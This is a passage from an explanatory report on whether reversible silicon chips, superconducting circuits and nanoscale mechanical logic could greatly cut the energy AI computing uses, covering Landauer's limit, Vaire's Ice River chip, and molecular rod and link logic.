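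These are companies' claims about model systems, and the GPU samples are a reason not to rely on them yet. But the physics is more relevant than random sampling, and IBM posts such challenges on a public tracker where anyone can try to match them. If a machine large enough to simulate FeMoco arrives in the early 2030s, it could plausibly settle some disputes about correlated materials within a few years. Any new chip material would still need manufacturing trials, so it is unlikely to affect the AI hardware of 2036.

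### Why code-breaking does little for AI

Breaking encryption is the best-established use of a large quantum computer. Much of the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and Huang and colleagues note that no one has found an efficient classical method despite decades of work and huge financial incentives. The problem also suits quantum hardware unusually well, because the input is a number of about 2,000 bits, the answer is just as short, and anyone can check it by multiplication. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with under a million noisy qubits could factor such a number in less than a week.

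Shor's factoring algorithm doesn't help train or run neural networks, because neither task involves factoring. A spy could use it to read badly protected traffic and perhaps steal a model's weights, which would spread an existing capability without adding a new one. Companies can prevent this by switching to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The algorithm may benefit AI mainly through funding, because governments that want code-breaking machines will pay for hardware of roughly the size that chemists need.

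## Can a chip recover the energy it computes with?

A silicon chip could in principle recover most of the energy it computes with if it were built from gates that never lose information. One such gate is the Toffoli gate, which quantum programs use but which also works on ordinary bits. This approach, called reversible computing, uses existing transistors but connects and powers them differently. In 2025 a test chip from Vaire Computing, a London start-up, cut the energy use of a simple adder by about 30%, and the company hopes for a 4,000-fold gain in energy efficiency.

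### Why erasing a bit costs energy

Both 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 equal 4, so the answer alone doesn't determine the inputs. Ordinary circuits lose information this way at almost every step. Landauer's 1961 argument links that loss to heat.

A single particle in a box with a partition down the middle can represent a bit. The bit is 0 when the particle is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the particle on the left, using a procedure that works whichever side it started on. It can remove the partition, let the particle move through the whole box, and push it back into the left half with a piston. Squeezing the particle into half the space takes at least *kT* ln 2 of work, which leaves the box as heat. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues came close to this limit in an experiment with a glass bead in a laser trap.

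A machine that has a record of the particle's position doesn't need the piston. It can leave a particle on the left where it is and gently move one on the right, with no minimum energy loss. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Landauer considered a computer that kept records of everything but gave up on the idea because the records would soon fill the memory.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains that a chip needs reversible logic to recover its energy, even if it will never get near the Landauer limit. Charging one wire in a present chip takes about 24 attojoules, or 8,000 times the limit, and Thornton puts the switching energy of CMOS at about a million times the limit. To take the charge off a wire gently, a circuit has to connect the wire to a supply at the same voltage, so it needs another signal that indicates whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0. Without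 that signal, the circuit can only dump the charge to ground, so erasing the bit turns all of the energy on the wire into heat, which is far more than the Landauer limit.

### Computing without erasing

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Three of the four possible input pairs give 0, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which pair went in. A Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again returns the third bit to 0.

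Suppose a circuit has to find out whether *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, using a scratch bit and an answer bit that both start at 0:

1. A Toffoli gate on *a*, *b* and the scratch bit sets the scratch bit to *a* AND *b*.
2. A Toffoli gate on the scratch bit, *c* and the answer bit writes the answer.
3. Repeating step 1 returns the scratch bit to 0, ready for reuse.

An ordinary circuit would do this with two gates. The reversible circuit needs three gates and an extra scratch bit, and it has to keep the inputs along with the answer.

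Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed in 1973 that the same method works for any computation. The machine records every step as it runs forward, copies the answer, then runs backward to clear the record. This takes about twice as many steps, and the record can grow very large before the machine clears it.

In 1989 Bennett found a way to keep the record small. To get through two segments of a calculation, the machine runs the first, runs the second, and then undoes the first, which makes three runs. It can treat the pair as one longer segment and repeat the trick. Each doubling in length triples the number of runs but adds only one stored result. For a calculation divided into 1,024 segments, the two methods compare as follows:

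| Method | Results stored at once | Segments run |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole record (1973) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Undo in nested pairs (1989) | 11 | 59,049 |

Designers can also compromise between these extremes. The overhead matters less for AI than for a long program with many dependent steps, because a multiplier is only a few dozen gates deep and can keep all its intermediate results until it has output the product. The chip must still erase whatever it no longer needs at the end, but it erases far fewer bits than a chip that erases at every gate.

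### Charging a wire slowly

Reversible logic makes it possible to recover the energy, but the circuit also has to move its charge gradually. An ordinary chip turns *CV*² into heat each time it charges and drains a wire. It loses half of that while charging the wire through a transistor, because the supply stays at full voltage while the wire's voltage rises from zero. Making the transistor a better conductor doesn't change this loss.

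In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises gradually over a time *T*, and the wire's voltage follows just behind. The charge *CV* then flows as a steady current of *CV*/*T*. A current *I* through a resistance *R* produces heat at a rate of *I*²*R*, so the total loss is

(*CV*/*T*)² × *R* × *T* = (*RC*/*T*) × *CV*².

The product *RC* is roughly the time the wire would take to charge by itself. If it is 10 picoseconds and the ramp takes a nanosecond, the circuit loses 1% of *CV*² instead of 50%. Doubling the ramp time halves the loss. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply with an equally small loss.

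*CV*² losses return if transistors switch at the wrong time. A transistor mustn't turn on while there is a voltage across it, because charge would rush through, and it mustn't turn off while it is carrying current. Breaking either of these design rules can cause substantial losses, according to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021).

### How leakage sets the best speed

The formula suggests that a slow enough circuit would lose almost nothing, but transistors also leak, and a slower cycle gives them more time to do so. Thornton writes the loss in a real circuit as

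*E*(*T*) = (*RC*/*T*) × *CV*² + *E*₀ + *P* × *T*,

where *P* is the power lost to leakage and *E*₀ is a fixed loss from imperfect switching. A longer ramp shrinks the first term and increases the last. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal. If τ = *CV*²/*P* is the time that leakage takes to waste *CV*², the best ramp time and the least loss are

*T* = √(*RC* × τ) and *E* = 2√(*RC*/τ) × *CV*² + *E*₀.

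The next table applies these formulas to the leakage figures that Ho and colleagues cite for two kinds of transistor. The assumptions are an *RC* of 10 picoseconds, one leaking transistor per wire, a wire that takes 24 attojoules to charge, and no fixed loss. The last row is calculated backwards from a 4,000-fold saving.

| Transistor | Time for leakage to waste *CV*² | Best ramp time | Saving over ordinary switching |
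|---|---|---|---|
| Older flat design | 3.7 nanoseconds | 0.2 nanoseconds | 5-fold |
| Low-leakage fin-shaped design | 190 microseconds | 44 nanoseconds | about 1,000-fold |
| Needed for a 4,000-fold saving | 2.6 milliseconds | 160 nanoseconds | 4,000-fold |

A clock cycle contains about four such intervals, because the voltage has to rise, hold, fall and hold again. The fin-shaped transistors would therefore run at about 6 megahertz, and a circuit with a 4,000-fold saving would have to run at about 1.6 megahertz. A GPU runs at around 2 gigahertz, over a thousand times as fast as that circuit. If *RC* were only 1 picosecond, the 4,000-fold circuit could run ten times faster, but still far slower than a GPU. These are rough estimates for the logic alone, excluding any losses in the power supply.

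### The supply that takes the energy back

The ramp has to come from a resonator, in which energy swings back and forth between two forms. In the simplest kind, it alternates between the electric charge on the chip's wires and the magnetic field of a coil. If a circuit made the ramp by feeding current from a fixed supply through a resistor, the resistor would turn the saved energy into heat.

The resonator loses some energy on each swing, in addition to what the logic loses. If the logic loses a thousandth of the energy per cycle and the resonator a tenth, the chip's energy use falls only about tenfold, and slowing the logic further saves almost nothing. Coils on ordinary chips are not very good resonators. Their quality factor, as radio engineers measure it, is typically 10 to 20, which means they lose roughly 30 to 60% of their energy per cycle. A chip with such a coil could cut its energy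 use only two- or threefold, however good its logic.

The resonator also has to produce the right shape of wave. A coil and a capacitor naturally produce a sine wave, which is always changing, but each stage of the logic has to hold its result steady until the next stage has used it. Vaire's white paper, *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, therefore describes a trapezoidal wave with flat tops and bottoms, and says that generating one is difficult, especially on the chip. The wave then has to reach every part of the chip without amplifiers, which would waste energy, so it weakens and distorts along the way.

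A resonator's frequency also depends on how much capacitance it drives. If more wires charge when the data contains more ones, the timing shifts with the data. Thornton notes that most adiabatic designs give each signal two wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite. Exactly one of the pair then charges on every cycle, which gives the charge a defined return path and keeps the load steady. This requires about twice as many transistors.

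*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) proposes storing the energy in superconducting inductors, which have no ordinary resistance. It predicts that, even with a changing load, about 29/30 of the energy would return on each cycle, a 30-fold saving. But superconductors must be kept very cold. Vaire instead plans to build a better resonator using a microscopic vibrating part. Boing Boing (2025), drawing on an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that this resonator is expected to recover 99.97% of the energy.

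### Slower chips, and more of them

When loss is proportional to speed, a chip at half speed uses half the energy per operation. It also does half as many operations per second, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the same work as the original on half the power. (Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four, but that figure is for power.)

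Many AI calculations can run in parallel, so they can often be spread over more chips. A chip running at a tenth of the speed draws a hundredth of the power, so a site with a fixed total power can run a hundred times as many chips, but together they do only ten times the work. In general, the work done at a fixed total power grows as the square root of the number of chips.

This is a poor bargain at current prices because chips cost far more than electricity. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up about 60% of the cost of owning an AI data centre. The table shows the cost of a fixed amount of work, with today's total set to 100, if all the other costs, including buildings and cooling, shrink in proportion to power, and if a reversible chip at full speed matches an ordinary one in price and efficiency. Both assumptions are generous to reversible chips.

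| Speed of each chip | Chips | Power | Cost at today's server prices | Cost if servers were ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 100 | 46 |
| Half | 2 | 1/2 | 140 | 32 |
| A tenth | 10 | 1/10 | 604 | 64 |

Running chips more slowly saves money only while the costs that depend on power exceed those that depend on the number of chips. At today's prices they don't, so halving the speed raises the cost by 40%. If servers were ten times cheaper, running them at about 40% of full speed would save a third.

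The calculation changes for an owner who can't get more power. Doubling a site's output within its existing supply would take four times as many servers, which would cost 240 instead of 60. The extra output would therefore cost 180, compared with 100 for the original output. The owner would profit if customers paid more than 1.8 times today's average cost for the extra output, which is plausible during a power shortage.

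A designer could also duplicate only the silicon that does the calculating, rather than the whole server. That silicon accounts for only about 14% of the component cost of AI chips, so using twice as much at half the speed would raise the component cost by 14%. Using ten times as much would more than double it. This approach would reduce only the energy used in calculating.

Reversible chips also have to compete with ordinary chips run slowly at low voltage, which can already cut switching energy to about a twelfth. Operators rarely accept that loss of speed. The best reason to accept it from a reversible chip is that its energy saving can keep growing as it slows down, well beyond a factor of twelve, if leakage and resonator losses are low enough.

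### What Ice River achieved

Engineers at MIT, including Vaire's Michael Frank, built reversible test chips in the 1990s. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites simulations in which reversible circuits made with an old 0.35-micrometre process used about a tenth of the usual energy. Frank says that Vaire's Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a pendulum-like power supply on the same piece of silicon, and that neither can save a meaningful amount of energy alone.

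Ice River uses an ordinary 22-nanometre manufacturing process. In *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, Earley told Clarke that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized". The logic consists of adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a row. The chip handles data at 500 megahertz.

Vaire measures its success with a recovery factor *R*, the energy that drives the logic in each cycle divided by the energy lost. An ordinary chip loses all the energy that drives its logic, so its *R* is 1. The fraction of that energy saved is 1 − 1/*R*.

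| | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation before manufacture | 2 | 50% |
| Ice River, capacitor array | 1.77 | 44% |
| Ice River, adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Vaire's long-term goal | 4,000 | 99.975% |

The measured factors come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in *EE Times*. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes the result of an August 2025 test as a saving of around 30% over a regular chip doing the same computation. But according to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire compared the resonator with a conventional square-wave driver, which switches the voltage abruptly. That comparison shows how much energy the resonator recovers, but not whether the adder uses less energy than the best ordinary adder made in the same process.

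An ordinary adder could well use less energy in that comparison. A wire in an ordinary circuit uses energy only when its value changes, but Thornton points out that an adiabatic circuit charges every node from its supply on every cycle. If a tenth of the wires in an ordinary circuit change at each step, the adiabatic version moves at least ten times as much charge, so it would need a recovery factor above 10 to use less energy. The gap is smaller for circuits whose wires change often, such as multipliers in heavy use.

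There is little evidence from outside Vaire. The company's white paper defines the recovery factor but contains no Ice River measurements. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*, reported an initial saving of 50% that nobody outside the company had verified, and said test kits were on their way to customers and laboratories. Nobody appears to have published an independent test since. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still faces a challenge.

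Vaire's second chip should be a better test. Earley told Clarke that it would focus on the logic and aim for competitive performance, power and area. The company wants to reach 1 gigahertz. FirstPrinciples reports plans for a competitive chip in 2027 or 2028. As of late September 2026, Vaire's website listed awards and press articles but no results from a second chip. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early silicon as proof of concept.

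### From 1.41 to 4,000

eeNews Europe gives Vaire's goal as an AI processor approaching 4,000 times the energy efficiency of silicon. Earley has said that reaching 4,000-fold could take 10 to 15 years, which means between 2035 and 2040. To get there from the adder's result, Vaire would have to reduce the energy lost per cycle from 71% to 0.025%, or about 2,800-fold.

The planned resonator would use up nearly all of that allowance, so the logic would have to lose almost nothing. Recovering 99.97% of the energy corresponds to a factor of about 3,300, or 4,000 if the true value is at the top of the rounding range. By the leakage estimate above, the logic would also have to run at about 1.6 megahertz, so matching the speed of GPUs would take over a thousand times as many chips. Anyone quoting the 4,000-fold figure should therefore include the speed. Thornton makes the same point about adiabatic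 circuits in general, because running them more slowly makes their energy figures look better.

Savings in logic also don't fully carry over to a whole machine. When Liu and colleagues measured a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200, moving data took 17.9% of the energy. If reversible logic eliminated the rest, the GPU would use 5.6 times less energy. If it also recovered the energy spent moving data within the chip, only the 3.8% for main memory would remain, a 26-fold gain. The gain would be much smaller when generating text for a single user, because fetching the weights takes most of the energy.

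Even a smaller improvement, a recovery factor of 10 over the best ordinary circuit, would cut the energy used in logic by 90%, and leakage would allow a clock speed in the hundreds of megahertz. But to be ten times as efficient as the silicon of 2036, a machine has to be 50 to 300 times as efficient as today's. Reversible logic can't achieve that unless moving data also takes less energy.

### Area, tools, memory and wires

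Vaire describes the drawbacks as "slightly more silicon area" and a lower top speed. The two-wire designs that Thornton describes need about twice as many transistors, plus room for scratch bits, coils and several phases of the power clock. But a larger circuit can sometimes use less energy, because energy use in these circuits depends mostly on how many transistors each signal has to drive.

Supporters argue that stacking cool-running chips can make up for the lost space. Today's processors give off too much heat for designers to stack many layers of active logic. Layers that produce little heat could sit close together, which would also shorten the wires between them. The manufacturer would still have to make every layer, so stacking solves the problem of space better than that of cost. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing in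 more chips to compensate for their slowness pushes up the price.

Design software is another obstacle. Engineers describe an ordinary chip in code, and programs turn the description into billions of transistors. Designers of adiabatic circuits have mostly drawn them by hand, and Vaire designed Ice River partly that way. *RENESIS*, released in August 2026, is an open-source program that converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one. It checks that every change preserves the circuit's function, and it minimises energy, whereas earlier tools mostly minimised gate count or similar quantities. The program's optional optimisation steps improved 15 of the 19 circuits that Thornton had set aside for testing, and the median energy fell by 9%. That figure compares two adiabatic versions of each circuit and leaves out the power supply, so it is more a sign of progress on tools than evidence of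 savings over ordinary chips.

Vaire plans to put the reversible logic inside the chip and keep its inputs and outputs conventional, so existing software would still run and programmers wouldn't need to learn anything new.

Memory is harder to fix. Reading a standard memory cell drains its charge, and amplifiers then restore it without recovering the energy. A reversible processor that fetches its weights from such memory therefore uses the full energy of a conventional read for each one. Vaire proposes building machines from blocks that each have their own fast memory nearby. That would shorten the distance data travels, but an ordinary chip could get the same benefit from the same layout.

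Wires are a better opportunity because they probably account for most of the switching energy in a modern chip, and adiabatic switching can recover that energy too. But long wires need slow ramps, because doubling a wire's length doubles both its resistance and its capacitance, which quadruples *RC*.

### Superconducting circuits

Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, which removes the main source of loss in adiabatic switching. The basic switch in superconducting circuits is the Josephson junction, two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. In one type of superconducting logic, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, the direction of a small current represents a bit. A slowly rising supply current creates two stable states in the circuit, and a weak input determines which one the circuit settles into.

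These circuits use very little energy, but they run at about 4 kelvin, so a refrigerator has to remove the heat they produce. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 watts to remove one watt at that temperature. The Landauer limit for erasing a bit is only 0.04 zeptojoules at 4.2 kelvin, but adding the work of perfect cooling brings the total to exactly the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators are much less efficient. Large helium plants use a few hundred watts for each watt removed, and small ones can use thousands.

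The table assumes 500 watts per watt. For comparison, charging a wire in a present silicon chip takes about 24,000 zeptojoules.

| Circuit | Basis | Energy per step (zeptojoules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit when cold | With cooling (zeptojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux parametron cell at 5 gigahertz | Measured | 10 | 260 | 5,000 |
| Shift register | Measured | below 0.04 | below 1 | below 20 |
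| Shift register with reversible elements | Measured | 0.64 | 16 | 320 |
| Memory bit | Estimated | 0.2 | 5 | 100 |
| Erasing a bit on a billion-device chip | Modelled | 0.28 | 7 | 140 |

The parametron measurement appears in *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018), which describes the cell as not yet optimised. *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (Yamae, Takeuchi and Yoshikawa, 2019) cites simulations in which basic gates use less than *kT* per switch. With cooling included, the measured cell would use 5,000 zeptojoules, about a fifth of the energy needed to charge one silicon wire, but a logic gate contains several such cells.

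*Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) reports the lowest figure. The team sent magnetic vortices, each carrying a bit, around a ring of 256 junctions. The energy lost per shift stayed below the Landauer limit at speeds of up to about 1.4 gigahertz. Landauer's principle allows this because moving a bit destroys no information. Tolpygo and colleagues describe the result as a prerequisite for logic operations with equally small losses. When they added nSQUIDs, which have been proposed for reversible logic, the loss rose to 16 times the limit. They attribute the increase to vortices moving unevenly between the sections with and without nSQUIDs.

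*Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) models complete logic gates. In the usual flux parametron gate, when one input disagrees with the majority, the others push it back and it snaps to a different state, wasting far more energy than the Landauer limit. Herr's design copies the inputs to prevent this, then either passes the copies to later gates or erases them in a special circuit. With realistic manufacturing variation, each erasure would dissipate about seven times the limit, though circuits that reuse their copies would need fewer erasures.

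However, Herr expects this approach to perform about a thousand times fewer operations per second per unit of chip area than conventional superconducting logic, and sees slow clocks and long delays as barriers to high-performance computing. Superconducting circuits are also large. The junctions in the test ring were 50 micrometres apart, while a modern silicon chip fits hundreds of thousands of transistors into a square of that width. A large language model's weights would have to stay in another kind of memory, probably outside the coldest part of the refrigerator, and every wire into that part would let in heat.

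The memory bit in the table stores information in a single superconducting vortex. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports a claim that the bit has a million-fold energy advantage over today's chips. If cooling takes 500 watts for each watt of heat removed, the advantage falls to 2,000-fold. That would still be enormous if it held for a whole computer, but the claim is about a single bit.

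### Where energy recovery could pay first

Reversible chips make most sense where power or cooling is scarcer than silicon. SXSW London's *Rodolfo Rosini*, a profile of Vaire's chief executive, lists computing in orbit and edge devices, which run AI outside data centres, as aims of the company. A satellite gets power from solar panels and can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Extra chips weigh little compared with panels and radiators, so its designers might accept many slow chips to save power.

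Small sensors powered by batteries or by energy from their surroundings are another candidate, since they often have plenty of time for each calculation. Thornton thinks adiabatic logic suits repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, such as checking data for errors or looking up values in a table. In an AI accelerator, it could do the repeated arithmetic while ordinary logic handled control. Vaire also wants to license its resonator to other chip designers, who could use it in specialised chips for neural networks.

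Some researchers have developed adiabatic logic for security. An attacker can sometimes work out an encryption key by measuring how a chip's power use changes with the data. In a balanced two-wire circuit, one wire of each pair charges on every cycle whatever the data, so power use depends much less on the data. This could make a smart card more secure even if the circuit saved little energy.

Superconducting versions may find their first use inside quantum computers. Many qubits operate within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, and their control signals usually come through long cables from warmer electronics. Herr suggests putting flux parametron circuits beside the qubits to control and read them. Refrigerators can typically remove only millionths of a watt at those temperatures, so a slow, bulky circuit could be worth using if it gave off almost no heat.

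## Could nanometre-scale moving parts compute for AI?

Reversible silicon chips still lose energy because wires have resistance and transistors leak. A machine that represents bits by the positions of moving parts avoids both problems. Calculations suggest that mechanical processors less than a micrometre across could do over a thousand times as much computation per joule as Nvidia's Rubin GPU. But nobody can build them, because almost every atom would have to be in the right place. The mechanical logic that engineers can make today is larger, slower and less durable than transistors.

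### Rods that block one another

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler developed the best-known design, called rod logic. Its moving parts are rods about a nanometre wide that slide back and forth in a solid housing. The rods cross at right angles and have knobs along their sides. When a rod slides, its knobs move into or out of the path of the knobs on the crossing rods.

Suppose two input rods cross an output rod, and each blocks it when in the 1 position. A drive mechanism pulls on the output rod through a spring. If both inputs are 0, the output rod slides to its 1 position. If either input is 1, the output rod stays at 0 and the spring stretches, then returns its energy when the drive relaxes. This is a NOR gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NOR gates alone.

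### Locks and balances

*Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* reports that friction in the rods' bearings caused most of the energy loss in Drexler's design. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Merkle, Freitas and colleagues replaced the sliding parts with stiff links that pivot on joints. In a molecular version, the links would be nanotubes and each joint would turn around single chemical bonds.

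A lock consists of two parallelograms of links joined by another link. Either parallelogram can lean over to represent a 1. This tilts the connecting link so that it is no longer parallel to the sides of the other parallelogram. The other parallelogram then jams, so the two can't both be 1 at once.

A balance is a bar with a joint at each end and one in the middle. Pushing the middle moves whichever end is free. The simplest gate attaches each end of a balance to a lock. Every bit has two links, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. A cycle goes as follows:

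1. All the links start at rest, and both locks are free.
2. The input bit arrives. If it is 0, its 0 link pushes the first lock, which blocks one end of the balance.
3. A clock mechanism pushes the middle of the balance. Only the other end can move, and it pushes an output link.
4. The output link sets a lock in the next gate, which copies the bit.
5. The clock pulls the balance back, the links return to rest, and the gate can take new data.

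A NAND gate chains several balances so that the inputs steer the clock's push towards one output link or the other. Merkle and colleagues also designed a Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third is 1. It is reversible, and running the clock backwards sends the data from the outputs to the inputs.

### How little energy the parts could lose

These gates can be reversible, so they can in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit. Running them more slowly keeps saving energy, because they have no leakage current and friction in a molecular joint falls as the joint turns more slowly.

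Merkle and colleagues used simulations of a single joint to calculate a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per movement at 100 megahertz, and about ten times that for a whole lock. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) gives Drexler's figure for a rod-logic gate.

| Event | Energy (zeptojoules) |
|---|---|
| Charging one wire in a present silicon chip | 24,000 |
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 2.9 |
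| One cycle of Drexler's gate at 1 gigahertz | 0.013 |
| Friction in one lock at 100 megahertz | 0.000024 |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable, because a gate contains several locks and friction at 1 gigahertz would be ten times higher. At the same speed, a lock would still lose about two million times less energy to friction than an adiabatic silicon wire with an *RC* of 10 picoseconds loses to resistance.

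Stiff joints protect the gates from thermal jitter. Merkle's team calculated that pushing a joint sideways by one nanometre would take 13 billionths of a newton. At room temperature, it would shake by only about 0.02 nanometres, a fraction of an atom's width, while the lock's moving parts would swing by up to 10 nanometres. Moving them at 100 megahertz would take less than a thousandth of the force needed to break a carbon bond.

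### A megawatt per cubic centimetre

Drexler's reference processor has a million gates and 10,000 registers, which store bits. It would fit in a cube about 400 nanometres wide, run at a gigahertz and use 60 nanowatts. The gates use only 13 of those nanowatts. Erasing every register once per cycle would add at least 29, because the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit.

At one operation per cycle, a processor using 60 nanowatts would deliver about 17,000 TOPS/W. If each of its operations does as much work as one of Rubin's, that is 1,700 times Rubin's 9.7 TOPS/W at 8 bits. A tenfold lead in 2036 would require a 50- to 300-fold gain, so this leaves a wide margin for the energy used by cooling and communication.

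Heat would still limit how tightly the processors could be packed. One cubic centimetre has room for 1.6 × 10¹³ of them, and

1.6 × 10¹³ × 60 nanowatts ≈ 940,000 watts.

A solid block the size of a sugar cube would give off about a megawatt, as much as 500 Rubin GPUs. Cooling it with water that warms by 50 degrees would take about 4.5 litres per second. Even if the water flowed through the cube's whole face, it would have to travel at 45 metres per second. Freitas describes a cooling system in which a refrigerant flows through branching channels at nearly the speed of sound.

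Designers could spread the processors out. The 1,800 watts that Rubin draws would run 30 billion of them, with a combined volume of only 2 cubic millimetres. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* also cites Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, though the clock would run slower.

Mechanical processors would probably remain slower than electronic ones, because atoms are thousands of times heavier than electrons. A push travels through diamond at the speed of sound, about 10 micrometres per nanosecond, so a large machine would need many small processors working independently. That suits AI, whose calculations can be divided among many processors.

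The design's greatest attraction for AI may be its memory. Freitas gives a density of 10 million bits per cubic micrometre for stacked register rods. At 8 bits each, the 27 billion weights of a medium-sized language model would fit in a cube 28 micrometres wide. The weights could then be stored beside the logic that uses them, instead of being fetched from main memory. But all of this is calculation, and nobody has tested a rod-logic gate of this size.

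### What happened when simulated gates got hot

The design calculations mostly treat one part at a time. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, tested how parts work together by simulating small molecular gates, including the random jostling caused by heat. They calculated the work needed to drive a simulated NAND gate and a half-adder, which adds two bits, at 1.44 to 2.87 gigahertz. Slower clocks reduced the work, as the theory of reversible computing predicts.

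Isolated gates worked well, but they made more errors when connected. When each gate pushed the next directly, the error rate was 4.6% in one case and 12.9% in another. An AI chip would need a far lower rate. An 8-bit multiplier has a few hundred gates, so even if each gate failed only once in a thousand operations, about a quarter of the products would be wrong.

Seet and colleagues solved the problem by driving successive stages with separate clock signals, so that one stage holds its position while the next moves. This gave them a working half-adder. Merkle's design uses the same remedy, with a four-phase clock and locks that stop any force from travelling further than two cells. The simulations are good evidence that gigahertz mechanical logic can work at room temperature, but a half-adder is tiny compared with a million-gate processor.

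### Friction, inertia and the cost of an answer

The low figures for friction come from a model of an isolated joint. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that links and neighbouring joints could change the drag. They expect the links to make each joint stiffer, and suggest pairing joints so that one climbs a small energy barrier while the other descends, like an elevator and its counterweight.

Seet and colleagues also object that the moving parts in larger designs carry a lot of kinetic energy. One of Merkle's locks contains 120,695 atoms. If half of its mass swings by 10 nanometres at 100 megahertz, as the design paper assumes, its kinetic energy peaks at about 18 zeptojoules. That is six times the Landauer limit and over 700,000 times the friction loss. The clock would have to recover almost all of it on every swing.

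Merkle replies that the clock can store and return energy, much as a flywheel does. If it recovered 99.97%, the figure Vaire is aiming for in its electrical resonator, the loss would be about 0.005 zeptojoules. Friction would add little to this, and the total would still be hundreds of times below the Landauer limit.

Parts that snap into place or collide also waste energy by setting off vibrations. *Mechanical computing systems* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2019), a patent on the link-and-joint design, covers mechanisms that release stored energy only as fast as the clock moves. It also argues that even irreversible mechanical logic could greatly outperform present computers, because those computers operate so far above the Landauer limit. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, owns the patent and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

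Getting results out of a mechanical computer would also be difficult. Merkle and colleagues propose letting the output links move a capacitor plate or a tiny mirror, which ordinary electronics could then read. But charging a single silicon wire takes as much energy as 1.8 million cycles of Drexler's gate. Like an optical chip, a mechanical computer would therefore have to do a great deal of computation for each conversion. A language model could meet that condition if the machine held all the model's weights, because each token takes billions of operations to calculate and only a few bytes to send.

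### Why nobody can build the molecular versions

Drexler's processor would weigh about 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, the mass of about 5 billion carbon atoms. Scientists have placed individual atoms with a scanning probe microscope since 1989. At one atom per second, they would need 160 years to build a single processor. Matching Rubin's peak speed would take more than 17 million processors.

Experiments with this kind of microscope have produced simple mechanical devices. In 1996 researchers at IBM in Zurich slid ball-shaped carbon molecules along steps in a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. That year another group made a latch about 50 nanometres across and moved it with a microscope probe. IBM researchers later built logic circuits from carbon monoxide molecules that toppled one another like dominoes. But they worked only near absolute zero, and the researchers had to reset the molecules one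 by one with the microscope.

The most developed commercial use of atom placement is in quantum computing, where the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing positions phosphorus atoms in silicon to make qubits. The company has to place only a few atoms with great precision inside an ordinary crystal, whereas rod logic needs billions of atoms in a three-dimensional structure with parts that move freely. Chemists can make vast numbers of identical molecular rotors and shuttles at once, but they can't yet assemble them into a rigid machine.

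*Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* concluded in 2021 that the necessary technology did not exist and might not exist for some decades. Seet and colleagues likewise say that making their gates is not yet practical. AI might speed up the research, but there is no prototype of a suitable factory for it to improve.

Manufacturing would also have to be very accurate. If one atom in a billion were misplaced, the average processor would contain five defects, any of which might jam a gate. At one in ten billion, about 60% of the processors would have no defects, and a machine could switch off the rest, as chipmakers already do with faulty sections of a GPU. Merkle's team expects molecular parts not to wear, because they don't lose material gradually as larger parts do. Radiation or an unwanted chemical reaction could still break a bond, so a long-lived machine would also need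 spares.

The team also proposes a version that existing factories could make, with thin, flexible strips in place of the joints. With strips 2 micrometres wide, a piece of silicon 2.8 centimetres square could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about as many, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

### Vibrating beams

Engineers have built mechanical logic at larger scales since at least 1990, when a University of Minnesota group made NAND and NOR gates from sliding parts about 30 micrometres long. Many newer devices represent bits by how strongly a beam or membrane vibrates.

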